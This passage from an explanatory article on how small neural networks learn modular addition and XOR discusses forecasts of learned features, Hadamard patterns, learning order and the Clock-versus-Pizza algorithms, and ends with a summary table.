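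The theory also implies that a neuron's response must contain a squared term near zero. Networks with tanh activations, which lack this term, generalised poorly, while networks with squaring activations did well. ReLU networks also did well, although the derivation doesn't strictly apply to them because ReLU has a kink at zero.

The same method also gives a forecast for XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 5 XOR 3 is 6, since 101 and 011 differ in the first two places. For the numbers 0 to 63, the patterns that all the signatures only rescale are lists of +1s and −1s, known as the Hadamard basis, rather than smooth waves. One such pattern is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. In the trained network, each neuron that grew was concentrated on one of these patterns.

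The forecast was correct, but earlier work already pointed to the same answer. These numbers form a group under XOR, and the Hadamard patterns are its irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues' results suggest that a network would learn these representations. The signature method would be more useful for operations that do not form a group, if their tables share such a set of patterns.

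Wang and colleagues also used the signatures to explain another result that researchers had already observed: the loss on randomly labelled examples falls faster at first than the loss on correct ones. Examples that share both a number and an answer reinforce each other. In correct modular addition, two different pairs that share a first number never have the same answer, but random labels create such matches. When a tenth of the labels are random, a randomly labelled example has about two matches on average, and a correctly labelled one has about 0.2.

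### What can be forecast before training

None of these theories predicts whether a transformer will use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The only guide is the trend in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, where models tended towards the Clock as their attention got closer to ordinary attention and towards the Pizza as they got wider.

| What to forecast | Information needed | Forecast | Tests so far | Explained only after discovery? |
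|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family of features | The operation or its training table | Waves for modular addition, irreducible representations for other groups | Many designs for modular addition, fewer for other groups | Yes, for waves and for the first groups; no for XOR |
| Order of learning | Strength of each wave in the input list | Strongest first | Close match in small two-layer networks | No |
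| Frequency of each neuron | Exact starting weights | The strongest and best-aligned wave usually wins | 93% of the neurons that developed a frequency, mod 7 | Yes, then tested as a forecast |
| Number of frequencies | Network design | All of them, for one layer without embeddings | Holds for that design, fails for transformers | Yes |
| Number of neurons | Number of frequencies and of inputs | Six per frequency for two inputs and squaring neurons | Worked for p = 20; roughly right in Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues' 2,205 networks | No |
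| Clock or Pizza | Attention design and width | Only a trend, not a theory | Zhong and colleagues' trained networks | Yes |
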